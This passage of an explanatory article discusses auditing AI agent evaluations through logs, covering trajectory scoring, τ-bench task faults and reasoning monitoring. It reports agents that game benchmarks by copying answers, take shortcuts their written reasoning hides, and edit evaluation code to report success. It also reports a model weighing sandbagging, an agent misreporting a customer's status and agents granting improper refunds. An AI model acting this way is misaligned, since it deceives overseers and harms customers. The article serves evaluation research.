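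Better state checks could catch some of these problems, for example by comparing the flight time in the agent's message with the one in the database. Checking consent requires a record of the conversation and the agent's actions, because the customer has to agree to the right price before the agent makes the charge.

### Right answers from the wrong evidence

The route also matters when an agent answers questions from a company's documents. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a question about whether an employee called Morgan could have known by 5 March that a client might leave. An agent might answer yes because the client appears in a report dated 12 March. That answer may be correct, but a report from a week later can't establish it. Similarly, an agent might correctly say that nobody wrote a review of an incident after searching only one of the places where the review could have been.

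GroundEval checks for this with a fixed program instead of a judge. A person first approves a list of requirements that the program can read, including which sources the agent must search, which ones each employee may access, and the latest date a document can have. Software records every search the agent runs and every document it opens. The program compares this log with the requirements and calculates

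score = (a × answer score + t × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

where a and t are weights that add up to 1, and v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke limits on access or dates. For questions about whether something is absent, a is 0.3 and t is 0.7. Suppose the trajectory score is simply the share of required places searched. An agent that correctly reports a missing review after searching one place out of four then gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.48. If it searches all four but a quarter of its calls break the limits, it gets 1 × 0.75², or 0.56.

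Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about an invented company. In one case, the agent claimed that a page didn't exist, although it had never opened the page. Two model judges, which saw only the question and the answer, rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85. This was therefore a hidden-state error, and the comparison doesn't show how well the judges would have done with the agent's log.

The agent's answer was also wrong, as it was in all three of Flynt's detailed examples, so an ordinary answer key would have caught these failures. Flynt suggests that plausible answers often rest on invalid evidence, but doesn't count how many right answers did. The test may also have problems, because the agent scored lower with the documents than without them on two of the three kinds of question.

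The method can reliably show that an agent never opened a document, if recorded calls were the agent's only way to get the information. It can't detect evidence that was already in the agent's instructions. It also can't show that an agent used what it opened. In another of Flynt's examples, the agent opened a ticket that listed the next document it needed, then ignored the reference and drew the wrong conclusion.

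### What reading the logs changed

Reading logs can raise an agent's score as well as lower it. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined attempts by 13 models at the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks and found faults in 25 of the tasks. Nine had expected actions that contradicted the airline's rules, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

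On average, the models completed 20.8% of all the tasks in five attempts out of five. Without the faulty tasks, this rose to 40.0%. The two figures imply an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks:

(0.208 × 50 − 0.400 × 25) / 25 = 0.016

The researchers developed their criteria partly from tasks that almost every agent failed. Removing such tasks raises the average whether they are faulty or just hard, so the result depends on the manual review that followed. The criteria also applied only to attempts the benchmark had marked as failures, so this audit couldn't find false successes. Cao and colleagues looked for violations only among the successes, and their scores fell. Neither audit alone gives a corrected score for the benchmark.

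Logs can also show that agents with similar scores fail in different ways. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the rules forbid. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally reliable on the benchmark overall, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline would presumably prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

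Kirgis and colleagues collect cases where agents got the right result without doing the work. Web agents found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers. Coding agents looked up a later version of the code in the project's history. One agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the supplied scripts, but it read the results from text files instead.

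### How an audit works

An audit starts with a specific purpose. The example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses logs from 40 cybersecurity challenges to check whether the evaluation worked as intended. The purpose determines which mistakes matter most. If auditors are looking for agents that delete databases, they can easily dismiss a few false alarms but must not miss a real case. If they want to know how much a habit affects an agent's success, false alarms and missed cases will both distort the answer.

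The logs must contain everything an auditor needs to check how the agent reached the end state, including its instructions, its tool calls, the responses to those calls, and the final grade. Without the instructions, the auditor can't tell whether an unusual method was forbidden. The software that runs the agent should record all this, because the agent's own summary could leave out an important step.

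Next, the auditors read some logs and turn their general question into a list of specific ones. To find faulty tasks, Kirgis and colleagues asked in order:

1. Did the benchmark mark the attempt as a failure?
2. Did the agent follow the written rules?
3. Did it reasonably do what the customer asked?
4. Does a fault in the task explain the failure?

Only an attempt with four "yes" answers indicated a faulty task. A model applies these questions to every log and must cite evidence from the transcript. People then review its answers, preferably including some for logs that weren't used to write the questions.

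Kirgis and colleagues compared two models and an earlier manual audit, by Cuadron and colleagues, with their own manual review:

| Reviewer | Faulty tasks flagged, of 25 | Sound tasks flagged, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 |
| Earlier manual audit | 20 | 4 |

The models missed very little but raised many false alarms. At least one model flagged 39 of the 50 tasks, so a person who checked every flagged task would have skipped only 11. The two manual audits disagreed about nine tasks (a kappa of 0.64), so some of the models' apparent errors may be matters of judgment.

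Screening saves far more work when the problem is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 logs contain a serious violation, and that a model flags 95 of these along with 5% of the clean logs. People then read 590 logs instead of 10,000. At ten minutes each, this takes about 98 hours instead of 1,667.

It is harder to find out how many violations the model missed. In this example, the 9,410 unflagged logs contain five violations. If people read 200 of these logs at random, they will probably find none, but the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 141 missed violations. Planting known violations in some logs, as in mutation testing, takes less work and measures how many the model catches, at least for the kinds that someone thinks to plant.

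Kirgis and colleagues consider log analysis slow and expensive, but cheaper than running more attempts. One reason is that an agent typically processes the whole conversation again at every step. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, while a judge model can read the finished log once for 20,000. The savings shrink if the auditors often revise their questions and have the model read everything again. Human review adds to the cost, and for this study it included a close reading of hundreds of logs from several benchmarks.

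### When written reasoning becomes an appearance

Many logs include the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which can reveal things its actions don't. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose in a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. Its final answer would have looked the same if it had never considered this.

But reasoning is also text that the model produces, and training can change it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated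 with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning fell by about 10%, and the number of related terms fell much more, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and had become about four times as likely to take one without mentioning it. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the reward, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so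 the exact numbers may not carry over to other systems.

Reasoning can also become misleading without a penalty aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting policy, learned to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the starting model normally wrote about solving problems honestly, so the penalty encouraged the trained model to keep writing that way. Developers who want to monitor a model's reasoning therefore have to consider every part of training that affects the reasoning text, including parts unrelated to honesty.

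Logged actions are better evidence than the agent's reasoning because the agent doesn't write the log. If the software records that an agent opened a file, the agent did open it. But the agent chooses its actions, and some of them contain its own words. In the Gold member case, the false summary was part of a logged tool call. The log shows that the agent received "regular" from the database and then sent "Gold member" to a colleague. An auditor who read only the second entry could have made the same mistake as the colleague.

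Training on the log can also encourage actions that are only for show. An agent rewarded for searching every required source may learn to open them all and ignore the contents. Faking an action still takes more work than claiming to have done it, and some required actions are useful whatever the agent's reason for taking them. If an agent states the correct price and waits for the customer to agree only because the log will be checked, the customer can still refuse. The log has to be stored where the agent can't change it, since agents have already modified evaluation code to report success whether or not they succeeded.
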